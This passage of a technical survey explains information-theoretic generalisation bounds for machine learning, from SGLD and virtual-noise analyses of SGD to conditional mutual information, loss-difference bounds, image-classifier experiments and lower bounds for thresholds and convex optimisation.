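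For convex losses, Pensia and colleagues combine both effects in one formula. The noise adds dσ²/(2η) to their bound on the training loss, and this term grows with the number of weights, d. With the best σ and η and a long run, their bound on the excess risk is proportional to (d/n)^¼, where n is the number of examples. The bound is small only when there are far more examples than weights, and halving it takes 16 times as many examples. It is an upper bound, so SGLD may do better.

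Neu, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, likewise describe underfitting as the obvious drawback of real noise. They still find it plausible that SGLD can reach a lower excess risk than SGD, because noise at every step is known to help for some convex losses. In practice, however, an engineer has to set the noise before training and has no good way to find the right amount.

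### Noise that exists only in the proof

Ordinary SGD adds no noise. Given the data, the starting weights and the order of the batches, its output is fixed, so the divergence from a continuous reference is infinite. Neu and colleagues leave the algorithm alone and add the noise in the analysis. Next to the real path W_t they define a shadow path that makes the same moves plus normal noise:

W̃_t = W̃_{t−1} − η g_t + noise

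The gradient g_t still comes from the real weights, so the shadow path is simply the real path plus accumulated noise. Its final point W̃ carries finite information about S, and the step-by-step method applies to it. The result for W̃ then has to carry over to W, the model that the engineer keeps. The two gaps are related by

gap of W = gap of W̃ + [rise in training loss from W to W̃] − [rise in loss on new data from W to W̃]

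If the noise raises both losses equally, the last two terms cancel. They are small if the loss is *flat* around W, meaning that small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. Many researchers had already suspected that flat solutions generalise well, and this theorem includes flatness in a bound on generalisation.

The bound contains one more term because the reference run shares the shadow path but not the real weights, where SGD computed its gradient. The reference run's prediction is therefore worse if the average gradient changes quickly between nearby weights.

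The bound holds for every fixed noise level, so the analyst can choose the best one without retraining. More noise lowers the information term but increases the term for moving from W̃ to W. For one epoch with small batches and a smooth loss, Neu and colleagues obtain a gap that shrinks as n^(−1/3), but only with a step size of order 1/n. At the classical step size of order 1/√n their bound does not shrink, although other methods guarantee a gap of order 1/√n for convex losses. They also point out that the theorem does not explain why SGD would find a path that has small gradient variance and ends in a flat region of the loss.

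Wang and Mao (2021), in *On the Generalization of Models Trained with SGD*, removed the term for changing gradients. Their reference run predicts the same vector at a given step wherever the path is: the average gradient over fresh examples and over the weights that SGD might have reached. They call the average squared distance of the batch gradient from this vector the *gradient dispersion*. They also assume that the noise does not lower the loss on new data, and approximate the rise in training loss by the *total curvature*, the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each weight. With the best noise level, the bound is

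average gap ≤ (3/2) · [ (η²T/(4n)) · (sum of dispersions over the T steps) · (total curvature) ]^(1/3)

The table evaluates it for the running example, with a dispersion of 1 at each of 1,000 steps.

| Total curvature | Best σ | Bound on the average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0089 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.0041 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.0019 | 0.55 |
| 1,000 | 0.0009 | 1.19 |

Wang and Mao tested the formula on a network with one hidden layer trained on MNIST and on AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10, varying the width of the networks and the share of random labels. The estimated bound followed the trend of the measured gap in all cases. It fell as the networks became wider, whereas bounds based on parameter counts rise. They plotted the bound and the gap on a logarithmic scale, which makes a common trend easier to see than the distance between the curves.

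With noisy labels, the dispersion fell early in training, rose to a peak and then fell again. Training and test accuracy began to separate when the dispersion started to rise, which suggests that the network was starting to memorise labels. Shortening the gradients from that point on kept test accuracy on MNIST near 80% when a fifth of the labels were random.

They also turned the flatness term into a training method that penalises the rise in loss under random changes to the weights. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the method raised the test accuracy of VGG16, a standard network, from 72.16% to 75.09%. The gain on CIFAR-10 was under one point, about the same as that of other methods for reducing overfitting.

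### Batch size and the shape of the noise

In practice, models trained with small batches often generalise better. Neu and colleagues had already noticed that their bound instead favours large batches, because their gradients vary less. In *Leveraging Flatness to Improve Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGD*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10. As they reduced the batch size, the true generalisation gap fell but the bound of Wang and Mao rose. The curvature part of the bound followed the gap to some extent, but the part that sums the dispersion rose.

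Peng and colleagues attribute this partly to the shape of the noise. The loss of a trained network is flat in most directions and steep in a few. Noise of equal size in all directions has to be small enough for the steep ones, so it hides little information in the flat ones. Neu and colleagues had allowed the size of the noise to vary by direction, but the analyst had to fix the sizes before training.

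*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (Partohaghighi, 2026) relaxes this condition by letting the noise at each step depend on the earlier weights, batches and gradients of the same run, but not on the current batch. For example, the noise can be larger in directions where past gradients have varied a lot.

The reference run cannot depend on the training examples, so its noise level may differ from that of the real analysis. When it does, the bound has to include the KL divergence between two normal distributions with different covariances, which can be large. In a network with a million weights, a reference whose noise variance is 1% too small adds about 25 nats per step. Over 1,000 steps that is 25,000 nats, which alone gives a bound of 0.5 at n = 50,000. This extra term disappears if the noise level can be computed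 from the shadow path or from public information. If the noise is fixed in advance, the theorem reduces to the older bounds.

Peng and colleagues let the analysis depend on everything, including the training set and the final weights. They shift the trained weights W by an offset, then apply the shadow-path argument to the shifted weights. Models trained on different data end up with different weights, and the offset cancels part of this difference, mainly in flat directions, where moving the weights hardly changes the loss. According to the resulting bound, SGD generalises well if models from different runs differ mostly in flat directions.

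They trained six ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 for each setting. The new bound followed the measured gap when they changed the batch size, learning rate, amount of data, share of random labels, network size or weight decay. They report that the bound was a few per cent above the true gap.

This accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because the penalty for the offset is exactly the gap of W minus the gap of the shifted weights. In the comparison across batch sizes and learning rates, the offset moves every trained model almost exactly to its starting point plus the average displacement over all runs. That position does not depend on the training set, so its average gap is zero, and the penalty is the gap of W itself. The remaining error comes mostly from approximating the losses near W. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the information term almost vanishes in their experiments, that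 its trend with the learning rate is still wrong, and that the bound needs gradients on new data, which they estimate from held-out examples.

The offset is more clearly useful in theory. Mahdi Haghifam and others proved in 2023 that, for gradient descent on certain convex problems, mutual information bounds do not shrink with n, even when the analysis includes normal noise. Peng and colleagues use a separate offset for each training example to obtain a bound on the excess risk that shrinks as 1/√n, the best possible rate. Their proof uses the fact that replacing one example moves the final weights only a little, so the trained model stays close to one that carries no information about that example.

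## Asking only which examples were used: conditional mutual information

Noise, whether real or used only in the proof, keeps the information in a network's weights finite. Without it, if the data are continuous, I(W;S) is infinite for a model that stores a single training image exactly, although one memorised image in 50,000 hardly affects the generalisation gap. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, avoid the infinity in another way. They imagine an observer who holds the training examples mixed with an equal number of fresh ones, and measure how much information the model gives the observer about which examples the algorithm used.

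### Pairs and hidden coins

We draw 2n examples independently from the data distribution and arrange them in n pairs. For each pair, we toss a fair coin to decide which of the two examples goes into the training set. We then train the model on the n chosen examples. The n examples left out are called *ghost* examples.

Write Z̃ for the list of pairs and C = (C₁, …, Cₙ) for the coins. The *conditional mutual information*, or CMI, is the information that the model gives about the coins to someone who knows all the pairs:

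CMI = I(W;C|Z̃)

The pairs and coins exist only in the analysis. The chosen examples are still n independent draws, so the algorithm has the same average gap as it would with an ordinary training set.

Each coin carries one bit, so the CMI is at most n bits, or n ln 2 nats, for every algorithm and every data distribution. It is zero if the algorithm's output does not depend on its data. A model that reveals k of its training examples and nothing about the others has a CMI of k bits, however detailed the examples are.

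The chain rule shows how this relates to the older quantity. W depends on the pairs and coins only through S, so

I(W;S) = I(W;Z̃) + CMI

The CMI therefore never exceeds I(W;S), as *Sharpened Generalization Bounds based on Conditional Mutual Information* proves. In the earlier example, W copies one fair flip with probability 0.9. The two flips in a pair agree half the time, and W then carries no information about which one the algorithm used. When they differ, W carries 0.531 bits. The CMI is the average, 0.266 bits, which is half of I(W;S).

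### From the coins to the gap

The proof follows the one for I(W;S), with the coins in place of the training set. Fix the pairs and let h be the average loss on the ghost examples minus the average training loss. The model was not trained on the ghost examples, so the average of h over real runs is the average generalisation gap.

Now keep the model but toss fresh coins that had no influence on its training. Each pair then contributes the difference between its two losses, divided by n, with a random sign. For losses between 0 and 1 this contribution lies between −1/n and 1/n and averages zero, so the average of e^(λh) is at most exp(λ²/(2n)). The Donsker–Varadhan formula gives

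CMI ≥ λ · (average gap) − λ²/(2n)

and the best λ, which is n times the average gap, turns this into

|average gap| ≤ √( 2 · CMI / n )

Suppose a model reveals 500 of 50,000 coins and nothing about the rest. Its CMI is 500 · ln 2 ≈ 347 nats, and the bound on the gap is about 0.12. If the training loss is zero, a second theorem of Steinke and Zakynthinou bounds the average loss on new data by CMI/(n ln 2), which is 0.01 here.

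The square-root bound with CMI has a factor of 2 where the bound with I(W;S) has ½, because the difference between two losses has twice the range of one loss. The CMI bound is therefore tighter only when I(W;S) is more than four times the CMI. *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density* (2020) states an equivalent condition. In the example with one flip, the CMI bound is 0.61, the I(W;S) bound is 0.43, and the true gap is 0.4.

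Like I(W;S), the CMI is an average, so it can be small even if the algorithm memorises its training data in rare cases. A bound that uses only the CMI therefore cannot guarantee a failure probability below about CMI/n, with the CMI in bits.

### Algorithms with a small CMI

We can bound the CMI of some algorithms in advance. If an algorithm satisfies differential privacy with parameter ε (replacing one example changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε), its CMI is at most ε²n/2, and the average gap is at most ε. Under a weaker stability condition, where replacing one example changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most δ, the CMI is at most δn nats. This weaker condition gives no such bound on I(W;S).

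Some algorithms use only k of their n examples to build the model. Steinke and Zakynthinou bound the CMI of such a *compression scheme* by k · ln(2n). For k = 500 and n = 50,000 that is 5,756 nats, and the bound on the gap rises from 0.12 to 0.48. It rises because the algorithm picks its 500 examples after seeing all 50,000, so the choice may reveal something about the others.

Haghifam, Dziugaite and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Unified Information-Theoretic Framework for Generalization*, removed the logarithm for schemes in which deleting an unused example never changes the result. One such scheme is the support vector machine, which separates two classes by the plane with the widest margin and depends only on the examples nearest that plane. In d dimensions, its CMI is at most 2(d+1) bits when a plane can separate the classes perfectly. With ten dimensions and 1,000 examples, the average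 error on new data is therefore at most 2.2%.

### A reference distribution that uses every pair

The golden formula holds for any side variable, and here that variable is the list of pairs:

CMI = average of D( P(W|S) ‖ Q_Z̃ ) − average of D( P(W|Z̃) ‖ Q_Z̃ )

The reference Q_Z̃ may depend on all 2n examples in any way, but not on the coins. The best reference, P(W|Z̃), is the average of 2ⁿ output distributions, one for each way the coins could fall. By the earlier rule for averaging K candidates, the divergence of each output distribution from this average is at most ln K. Here K = 2ⁿ, so the bound is n ln 2 again.

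Hellström and Durisi (2022), in *A New Family of Generalization Bounds Using Samplewise Evaluated CMI*, note that any such reference can replace the true marginal in their bounds, which sometimes makes the bounds more tractable. They add that the construction automatically supplies a data-dependent prior, without setting aside part of the training set.

For the noisy average of 100 normal examples in ten dimensions, with v = 1 and τ² = 0.01, I(W;S) was 3.47 nats, and a reference had to be centred on the unknown mean to achieve this value. Given the pairs, we can instead centre Q on the average of all 200 examples, with variance 0.015. The average divergence is then 5 · ln 1.5 ≈ 2.03 nats, whatever the true mean is. Without noise, I(W;S) is infinite, but the CMI is 100 · ln 2 ≈ 69 nats.

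That last value is the maximum, because someone who knows the pairs can check which choice of examples produces exactly the observed average. Most deterministic algorithms also reach the maximum, since each choice of training examples leads to slightly different weights. The bound on the gap is then √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, which is vacuous.

### From weights to loss differences

The proof uses the model only through its losses on the paired examples. The bound therefore still holds if we replace the model in the mutual information with anything that determines those losses.

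In *Information-theoretic generalization bounds for black-box learning algorithms*, Harutyunyan, Raginsky and colleagues (2021) replaced the weights with the model's predictions on the pairs. They give the example of an algorithm that learns a threshold on a line and hides its training set in the threshold's insignificant digits. All the coins can be recovered from the threshold but not from the predictions, because a threshold can label 2n points in only 2n + 1 ways. For n = 50,000, they limit the information in the predictions to 12.5 nats, which gives a bound of 0.022.

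Hellström and Durisi then used the information in the losses, which Steinke and Zakynthinou had called *evaluated CMI*. Wang and Mao (2023), in *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds from Supersamples*, kept only Δᵢ, the difference between the model's two losses on pair i, which gives the *loss-difference CMI*.

Given the pairs, one can compute the predictions from the weights, the losses from the predictions, and the difference from the losses, without looking at the coins again. By the data processing inequality, no step can add information:

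I(Δᵢ;Cᵢ|Z̃) ≤ I(losses;Cᵢ|Z̃) ≤ I(predictions;Cᵢ|Z̃) ≤ I(W;Cᵢ|Z̃)

With ten categories, a pair of predictions has 100 possible values, a pair of right-or-wrong losses has four, and the difference between the two losses has three. If a network misclassifies both images, the wrong categories it chose may help identify which image it trained on, but the losses do not include those categories. The difference also does not distinguish "both right" from "both wrong", neither of which contributes to the gap.

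Treating the pairs one at a time gives

|average gap| ≤ (1/n) · [ √(2 I(Δ₁;C₁|Z̃)) + … + √(2 I(Δₙ;Cₙ|Z̃)) ]

Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that when the bound uses predictions, single pairs make it tighter than larger groups do, so the version that is easiest to compute is also the tightest. Wang and Mao showed that one can also drop the conditioning on the pairs. Since the coins are independent of the pairs, I(Δᵢ;Cᵢ) is at most I(Δᵢ;Cᵢ|Z̃).

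A bound on the information in the weights covers every loss function at once, whereas the loss-based quantities cover only the loss function used to compute them. The loss-based information also does not always vanish, and *An Accuracy-Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information* (2026) proves lower bounds on it for several kinds of learner.

### An exact formula at zero training error

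For right-or-wrong losses and an algorithm that always fits its training set perfectly, Wang and Mao turned the bound into an equation. The training example in each pair has loss 0. If the model misclassifies the ghost example, the sign of the difference shows which of the two it was, and the coin is known. If the model gets both right, the difference is 0 and shows nothing. Hence

I(Δᵢ;Cᵢ) = (probability of misclassifying the ghost) · ln 2

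and the average over pairs, divided by ln 2, is the average error on new data.

The table shows three bounds for this case, assuming that all pairs behave alike. The middle one, by Hellström and Durisi, uses the binary KL divergence to compare the training loss with the midpoint of the training loss and the loss on new data. The midpoint is used because it is the expected loss on examples picked from the pairs by fresh coin tosses. At zero training loss, the bound equals 2 − 2e^(−I), where I is the information per pair.

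| True error | Information per pair, nats | Square-root bound | Binary KL bound | Information / ln 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.118 | 0.014 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.263 | 0.068 | 0.05 |
| 0.15 | 0.104 | 0.456 | 0.198 | 0.15 |
| 0.50 | 0.347 | 0.833 | 0.586 | 0.50 |

The first row is the earlier example with 500 coins out of 50,000. All the looseness in its bound of 0.12 comes from the square root.

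Haghifam and colleagues proved that, for any algorithm that always fits its training set, the error on new data tends to zero as n grows if and only if the evaluated CMI grows more slowly than n.

### Estimating the information from repeated runs

To estimate the loss-difference CMI, one fixes the pairs, tosses the coins, trains the model, and records each pair's coin and loss difference. Doing this 30 times with new tosses but the same pairs gives every pair 30 records, which fill a table with two rows for the coin and three columns for the difference. Applying the formula for mutual information to the observed frequencies gives the estimate. One then repeats the whole procedure with other pairs and averages the results.

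This recipe fails for the weights because two runs almost never end with exactly the same ones. Each set of weights then seems to identify its coin, so the estimate is close to ln 2 for every pair, whatever the true value is.

Even for losses, the estimate tends to be too high when the true information is small. Suppose the loss difference for some pair takes two values equally often and is independent of the coin. With 30 runs, chance imbalances still add about 0.15 on average to that pair's term in the square-root bound. This error doesn't arise when a trained network gets both images right in every run, because the loss difference is then constant and the estimate is exactly zero.

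### Results for image classifiers

Harutyunyan and colleagues first tested the prediction-based bound on telling the handwritten MNIST digits 4 and 9 apart. They trained a four-layer convolutional network with about 200,000 parameters for 200 epochs. They used the same starting weights and data order each time, which made the algorithm deterministic. Bounds that use the weights are vacuous in this setting. The prediction-based bound was informative even with 75 training examples, and it hardly changed when they widened the network to about 3 million parameters.

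In a second, harder test, they took ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on ImageNet, and trained it for 40 epochs on CIFAR-10. With 20,000 training images, the average gap was 5% and the bound was 16%. The bound was about three times the gap at every training set size.

We would expect a factor of this size even without estimation error. Suppose that 5% of images are hard, meaning the network misclassifies them unless it trained on them, and that it classifies all others correctly. The gap is then 5%. About 9.75% of pairs contain a hard image, and in these pairs the losses determine the coin. Each such pair contributes √(2 ln 2) ≈ 1.18, so the square-root bound is 11.5%.

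Hellström and Durisi repeated these experiments with losses in place of predictions. For the two digits they drew 5 sets of pairs and tossed the coins 30 times for each, which makes 150 training runs for each training set size. For CIFAR-10 they used 2 sets of pairs and 40 tosses, or 80 runs. Their binary KL bound was much tighter than the square-root bound on both tasks. With 75, 250 and 1,000 digits, every network reached zero training error, so the bound given by the information divided by ln 2 applied and was the tightest. With 4,000 digits, some networks made training errors, so that bound was not valid.

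They also replaced half or all of the digit labels with random ones. The bounds still gave reasonable estimates of the test error, where earlier bounds for random labels had been vacuous. In runs with different learning rates, widths and depths, the bounds correctly identified the settings with the lowest and highest test errors. The differences between settings were clear with 75 examples but small with 4,000.

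Both groups compared their bounds with Negrea and colleagues' bound for SGLD. After one epoch on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images, Harutyunyan and colleagues found a gap of about 0.02, a prediction-based bound of about 0.1 and an SGLD bound of about 0.45. On the two digits, the SGLD bound was tighter until epoch 12 but later became very large, while the prediction-based bound stayed close to the gap. Hellström and Durisi suggest that overestimated information may be one reason for the poor early results. This is plausible, because an undertrained network makes many errors that vary from run to run.

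Wang and Mao also tested their bounds on artificial data, where they could draw unlimited new pairs and repeat each experiment 5,000 times. When a linear classifier could separate the classes, their best bound nearly equalled the gap. With ten classes that no linear classifier could separate, the binary KL bound was always vacuous, and only the loss-difference bound without conditioning stayed below 1 at every training set size. On the two digits and on CIFAR-10, their bounds that add a term for the variance or sharpness of the training loss were clearly tighter than the binary KL bound.

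### Bounds without the square root

*Generalization Bounds via Conditional f-Information* (Wang and Mao, 2024) tightens the square-root bound when errors are rare. The square-root bound is loose in that case for the same reason as the bound with I(W;S).

They choose another test function. Let Gᵢ be the ghost's loss minus the training example's loss in pair i. With a fresh coin, Gᵢ averages zero, so 1 + tGᵢ averages exactly 1 for every t between −1 and 1. With ln(1 + tGᵢ) as the test function, the second term of the Donsker–Varadhan formula therefore vanishes:

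I(Δᵢ;Cᵢ) ≥ average of ln(1 + tGᵢ)

If the training error is zero, Gᵢ is 0 or 1, and letting t approach 1 gives the exact formula again. In general, Wang and Mao obtain

(average of Gᵢ)² ≤ 2 · [ average of Δᵢ² + |average of Gᵢ| ] · I(Δᵢ;Cᵢ)

The quantity to bound appears on both sides, so one has to solve for it. In the first row of the table above, where the average of Δᵢ² is 0.01, the result is 0.021 instead of 0.118.

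The same method works when other divergences replace KL divergence, giving measures of dependence that Wang and Mao call *f-information*. In their experiments, the squared Hellinger version did best.

The binary Jensen–Shannon bound of Dong, Guo and colleagues removes the remaining slack. For right-or-wrong losses, it is enough to look at one example of a pair. Let q be the error rate on this example when the model trained on it, and p the rate when it did not. The information that a single right-or-wrong result gives about the coin is

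H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

where H(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x. This is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two error rates. If one knows q and the information, and p is at least q, the formula determines p. For other losses between 0 and 1, one can first replace each loss by a random 0 or 1 with the same average.

Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026), in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors*, place this bound last in the sequence from predictions to losses to loss differences, as an exact description of the gap. Their framework varies the number of ghost examples, m, by choosing n training examples at random from n + m. With m = 1, the observer only has to find the one example left out, which means comparing n + 1 possible training sets instead of 2ⁿ. This takes less computation but gives a looser bound in their example of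 estimating the average of coin tosses. As m tends to infinity, the framework connects to the older bounds with I(W;S), since someone with unlimited examples in effect knows the data distribution. Some of their new bounds condition on a single example instead of a pair, and are tighter in their numerical tests.

### Many runs to explain one gap

The formulas are exact because they restate the quantity they describe. At zero training error, the loss-difference information equals the error on the ghost examples multiplied by ln 2, so estimating the information requires measuring that error.

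An engineer who has the data for such an estimate does not need the bound. The experiment with 20,000 CIFAR-10 images requires another 20,000 labelled images as ghosts. Used as an ordinary test set, these would give the error of one trained network to within about 0.3 percentage points at an error rate of 5%, after a single training run. The information-theoretic estimate took dozens of runs and gave an upper bound of 16% on the average gap. It also describes the training procedure, averaged over training sets, rather than the particular network the engineer keeps.

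Hellström and Durisi prove versions that hold with high probability for the observed pairs and coins. These replace the average information with the divergence between the distribution of losses for the actual coins and the distribution of losses averaged over all possible coins. Calculating the averaged distribution exactly would still require training on every possible selection of examples.

The estimates are more useful as explanations. They show that a network with millions of parameters can have a small generalisation gap because its losses contain little information about which examples it trained on, even when its weights identify all of them. The estimates also track the gap as the training set size changes and when the labels are random.

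A proof about the algorithm or its class of models can bound the information without repeated runs or fresh data. Harutyunyan and colleagues show that, for two-way classification, the information in the predictions is at most about d · ln(2en/d), where d is the VC dimension of the class. This gave the bound of 0.022 for thresholds. For a network that can fit every two-way labelling of its 50,000 training images, d is at least 50,000, so the limit is at least 84,000 nats. That is more than twice n ln 2, the limit that holds for every algorithm.

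## Proofs that accurate learning can require much information

A large upper bound on the information in a model, such as the 84,000 nats above, may only mean that the proof was loose, but a large lower bound shows that the information is large. By the golden formula, the average divergence from any reference Q is at least I(W;S). If I(W;S) exceeds 10,000 nats, then so does the average divergence from every Q chosen without the training examples, even if Q uses the unknown data distribution. Likewise, a lower bound on the CMI is a lower bound on the average divergence from every reference that depends on the n pairs but not on the coins that pick the training examples.

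These theorems concern learners that do well on a whole family of data distributions. Accuracy on a single distribution doesn't require any information about the training data, because a learner can ignore the data and always output the best model for that distribution. The theorems typically show that for every accurate learner, there is some distribution in the family on which its output reveals a lot about its training data.

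This argument does not apply when the reference Q can depend on a part A of the training set S. The average divergence then bounds only I(W;B|A), the information about the remaining part B given A. By the chain rule, I(W;S) = I(W;A) + I(W;B|A), and the first term may be nearly all of the total. In the shortlist method described earlier, I(W;S) is infinite if the shortlisted thresholds copy training points exactly. But with 500 examples in each part, a reference that spreads its probability evenly over the shortlist has a divergence of at most 6.2 nats.

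### Thresholds on a line

Learning a threshold is one of the easiest classification problems. N points lie in a row, each labelled 0 if it is below a hidden position and 1 otherwise, and the learner sees n labelled points. About 300 labelled points are enough for an error below 1% with probability 95%, however large N is.

Bassily and colleagues proved that this easy problem can still require information that grows with N. They showed that for every learner that always outputs a threshold and never makes a training error, some data distribution makes I(W;S) at least of order (log log N)/n² bits.

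In the proof, a deterministic learner receives a training set made of n − 2 copies of the first point labelled 0, a point i labelled 0 and a later point j labelled 1. The learner's threshold must lie between i and j. The thresholds go into a symmetric table with N = 2^k rows and columns. The threshold for i and j appears in row i, column j and again in row j, column i, and the diagonal entry in row i is i itself. Some row, and by symmetry some column, must then contain at least k + 1 different numbers.

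The proof is by induction on the size of the table, which we cut into quarters. If the claim holds for the smaller tables, the upper left quarter has a row with k different numbers, all from the lower half of the range, and the lower right quarter has a column with k different numbers, all from the upper half. This row and column cross in one cell. Its number is new to the row if it comes from the upper half of the range and new to the column if it comes from the lower half, so one of them has k + 1 different numbers.

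Suppose a row r has many different numbers to the right of the diagonal. The data distribution puts most of its weight on the first point, a little on r, and a little on the columns where the learner's answers differ. When a training set contains r once and one of these columns once, the learned threshold identifies that column. There are about k/2 possible columns, so the threshold gives about log log N bits of information. Such a training set has probability of order 1/n², which explains the divisor in the theorem. The same argument works for randomised learners, with output distributions that fall mostly in separate sets taking the place of different numbers.

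*A Direct Sum Result for the Information Complexity of Learning* (Nachum, Shafer and Yehudayoff, 2018) removes the divisor. Its proof needs to consider only learners that ignore the order of the examples, because shuffling the examples before training never increases the information. The paper also combines d threshold problems into one and shows that the required information roughly adds up, which gives a class of VC dimension d that needs on the order of d · log log(N/d) bits.

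These amounts are small unless N is astronomically large. The upper bound from the earlier section, log₂ log₂ N + 1, is 7 bits for the 2⁶⁴ numbers that a 64-bit computer can represent. With 1,000 examples, that limits the average gap to 0.05. The information required is a serious obstacle only on a continuum, where log log N is infinite.

Bassily and colleagues left open whether a learner could succeed with little information if it made some training errors or output something other than a threshold. Livni and Moran (2020) showed in *A Limitation of the PAC-Bayes Framework* that it cannot. For every algorithm that learns thresholds on the real line, there is a distribution, with labels that fit a threshold perfectly, for which the PAC-Bayes bound is arbitrarily large under every prior, including priors that depend on the data distribution.

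Conditioning on the pairs solves the problem. Take the learner that outputs the smallest training point labelled 1. It copies a real number from its data, so I(W;S) is infinite. Now suppose an observer knows all 2n candidate points. The smallest one labelled 1 is in the training set with probability ½. If it is not, the next smallest usually takes its place, which happens with probability ¼, and so on. The entropy of the output is then

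½ · 1 + ¼ · 2 + ⅛ · 3 + … = 2 bits

This learner makes no training errors, so with 1,000 examples the theorem of Steinke and Zakynthinou bounds its average error by 0.002. The actual average error is about 0.001.

A learner that is given the distribution of the inputs, but not how they are labelled, can also avoid the problem. Bassily and colleagues show that every class of VC dimension d then has an accurate learner with information of order d · log n, for any domain size. The difficulty with thresholds arises when one learner must handle all input distributions.

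### Convex problems and gradient descent

In *stochastic convex optimisation*, each example z defines a convex function f(w, z) of d weights. The learner looks for weights in a ball of radius 1 that minimise the average of f over the data distribution. The functions are not allowed to be steep:

|f(w, z) − f(w′, z)| ≤ ‖w − w′‖

The best possible guarantee on the excess risk is of order 1/√n in any dimension d, and stochastic gradient descent achieves it. Other algorithms that minimise the training loss can overfit badly unless n is of order d. A theory based only on the class of models therefore cannot explain why algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent generalise well, but one based on mutual information might, because mutual information depends on the algorithm.

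Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022), in *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, tested information-theoretic bounds on plain gradient descent, which reaches the optimal rate after about n² small steps. They first adapted the bounds to this setting. The adapted bounds limit the generalisation gap to at most a constant times √(information/n), and the paper shows that this form is tight up to constants. They then constructed problems on which the information is too large for the bound to reach the optimal rate. The same failure occurs with I(W;S), the CMI, the versions for single examples, the version that uses only the losses, and both ordinary and conditional PAC-Bayes bounds.

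Gradient descent is deterministic, so infinite precision might again be the reason the information is large. To check this, Haghifam and colleagues added normal noise to the final weights in the analysis and let the size of the noise depend on the data distribution. They found that noise that hides enough information changes the loss too much.

Estimating a mean gives a numerical example of the conflict. Let each example be a list of d coin tosses, each recorded as +1/√d or −1/√d, so that every example has length 1, and let the loss be ‖w − z‖². The excess risk of w is then its squared distance from the true mean μ. For fair coins, the average of the n training examples has an excess risk of 1/n. Adding noise with a total squared length of 1/n doubles the excess risk, but the noise in each coordinate is then only as large as the sampling error. As in the earlier noisy average, this leaves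 0.35 nats of mutual information per coordinate, or 0.35d in total. Noise with ten times this squared length still leaves about 0.048d nats. With n = 100 and d = 10¹⁰, that is nearly 500 million nats, even though the excess risk has risen from 0.01 to 0.11.

### Information that grows with the dimension

A cleverer learner might avoid the factor d. Livni (2024), in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*, proved that none can. If a learner guarantees an excess risk of at most ε (below 1/54) from n examples, then for some distribution

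I(W;S) ≥ a constant · d/(ε⁵n⁶)

up to logarithmic factors. For an algorithm at the optimal rate, ε is of order 1/√n and the right-hand side becomes d/n^3.5. Dropping the constants, n = 100 and d = 10¹⁰ give 1,000 nats. The bound on the gap is then √(2 · 1,000/100) ≈ 4.5, whereas the true gap is about 0.1.

The constant in the proof is about 3 · 10⁻²⁹, so the theorem shows how the information scales but gives little indication of its size in a particular problem. The noisy average above carries far more information than the theorem requires.

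Livni's hard problem is estimating a mean with squared loss, an especially well-behaved convex problem. An elementary argument bounds its gap without information theory. If z̄ is the average of the training examples, the gap of any w is 2⟨w, z̄ − μ⟩, where ⟨a, b⟩ is the sum of the products of the coordinates of a and b. Since w has length at most 1, the gap is at most 2‖z̄ − μ‖, which is at most 2/√n on average. Livni concludes that any structural assumption under which the information bounds work would have to exclude even this simple class of functions.

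For learners that nearly minimise the training loss on this problem, the mutual information bound on the generalisation gap is at best of order √(d/n). Counting the points of a fine grid over the ball gives a bound of the same order for every algorithm, so the mutual information bound is no better here than one based on the number of parameters.

A reference Q built from part of the data does not help in this case. Livni's lower bound holds for the sum of the single-example terms I(W;Zᵢ), and because the examples are independent, the information about a part B of the data is at least the sum of these terms over B. If a random half of the examples is hidden from Q, the average divergence is at least half of Livni's total. The bound then divides this divergence by half as many examples, so the information per example is at least as large as before.

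### The fingerprinting argument

The proof treats each of the d coordinates as a separate coin with an unknown bias. Suppose a coin shows +1 or −1 with average P, and an estimator f guesses P from n tosses Z₁ to Zₙ. If P changes slightly, the average guess changes too. Differentiating the probabilities of the tosses gives

slope of the average guess = average of f · [(Z₁ − P) + … + (Zₙ − P)] / (1 − P²)

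Over a range of biases, an accurate estimator's average guess must rise about as fast as P, with a slope of about 1. By the formula, this slope implies a correlation between the guess and the particular tosses the estimator saw. An estimator that ignores its tosses has no such correlation, but its guess does not change with P, so it is wrong for most biases.

Results of this kind are called *fingerprinting lemmas*. The name comes from codes that mark each copy of a digital file so that the owner can trace a pirated copy, even if several buyers combined their copies to make it. In the version that Livni uses, P is uniformly random between −1/3 and 1/3, and a weighted correlation plus the squared error is at least 1/27 on average. If the average squared error is below 1/54, the average weighted correlation is above 1/54.

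Livni also proves that two suitably scaled variables with correlation β share at least β⁴/8 nats of mutual information. Each coordinate contributes very little, but summing over the coordinates gives the factor d.

The same correlation can identify individual training examples. Give each example z the score ⟨W, z − μ⟩, and let W be the plain average of n training examples whose coins are fair. Each training example makes up 1/n of W, so its score is about 1/n. A fresh example has an average score of zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(nd). For n = 100 and d = 1,000,000, a training example's score is about 0.01 and the standard deviation for a fresh example is 0.0001, so an observer who knows W and μ can pick out the training examples almost without error.

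### Counting examples instead of bits

Livni's theorem measures information in bits, and a single example in d dimensions can contain d bits. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a learner that memorises only one example, as Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024) point out in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*. They use the CMI instead, to which each example contributes at most one bit.

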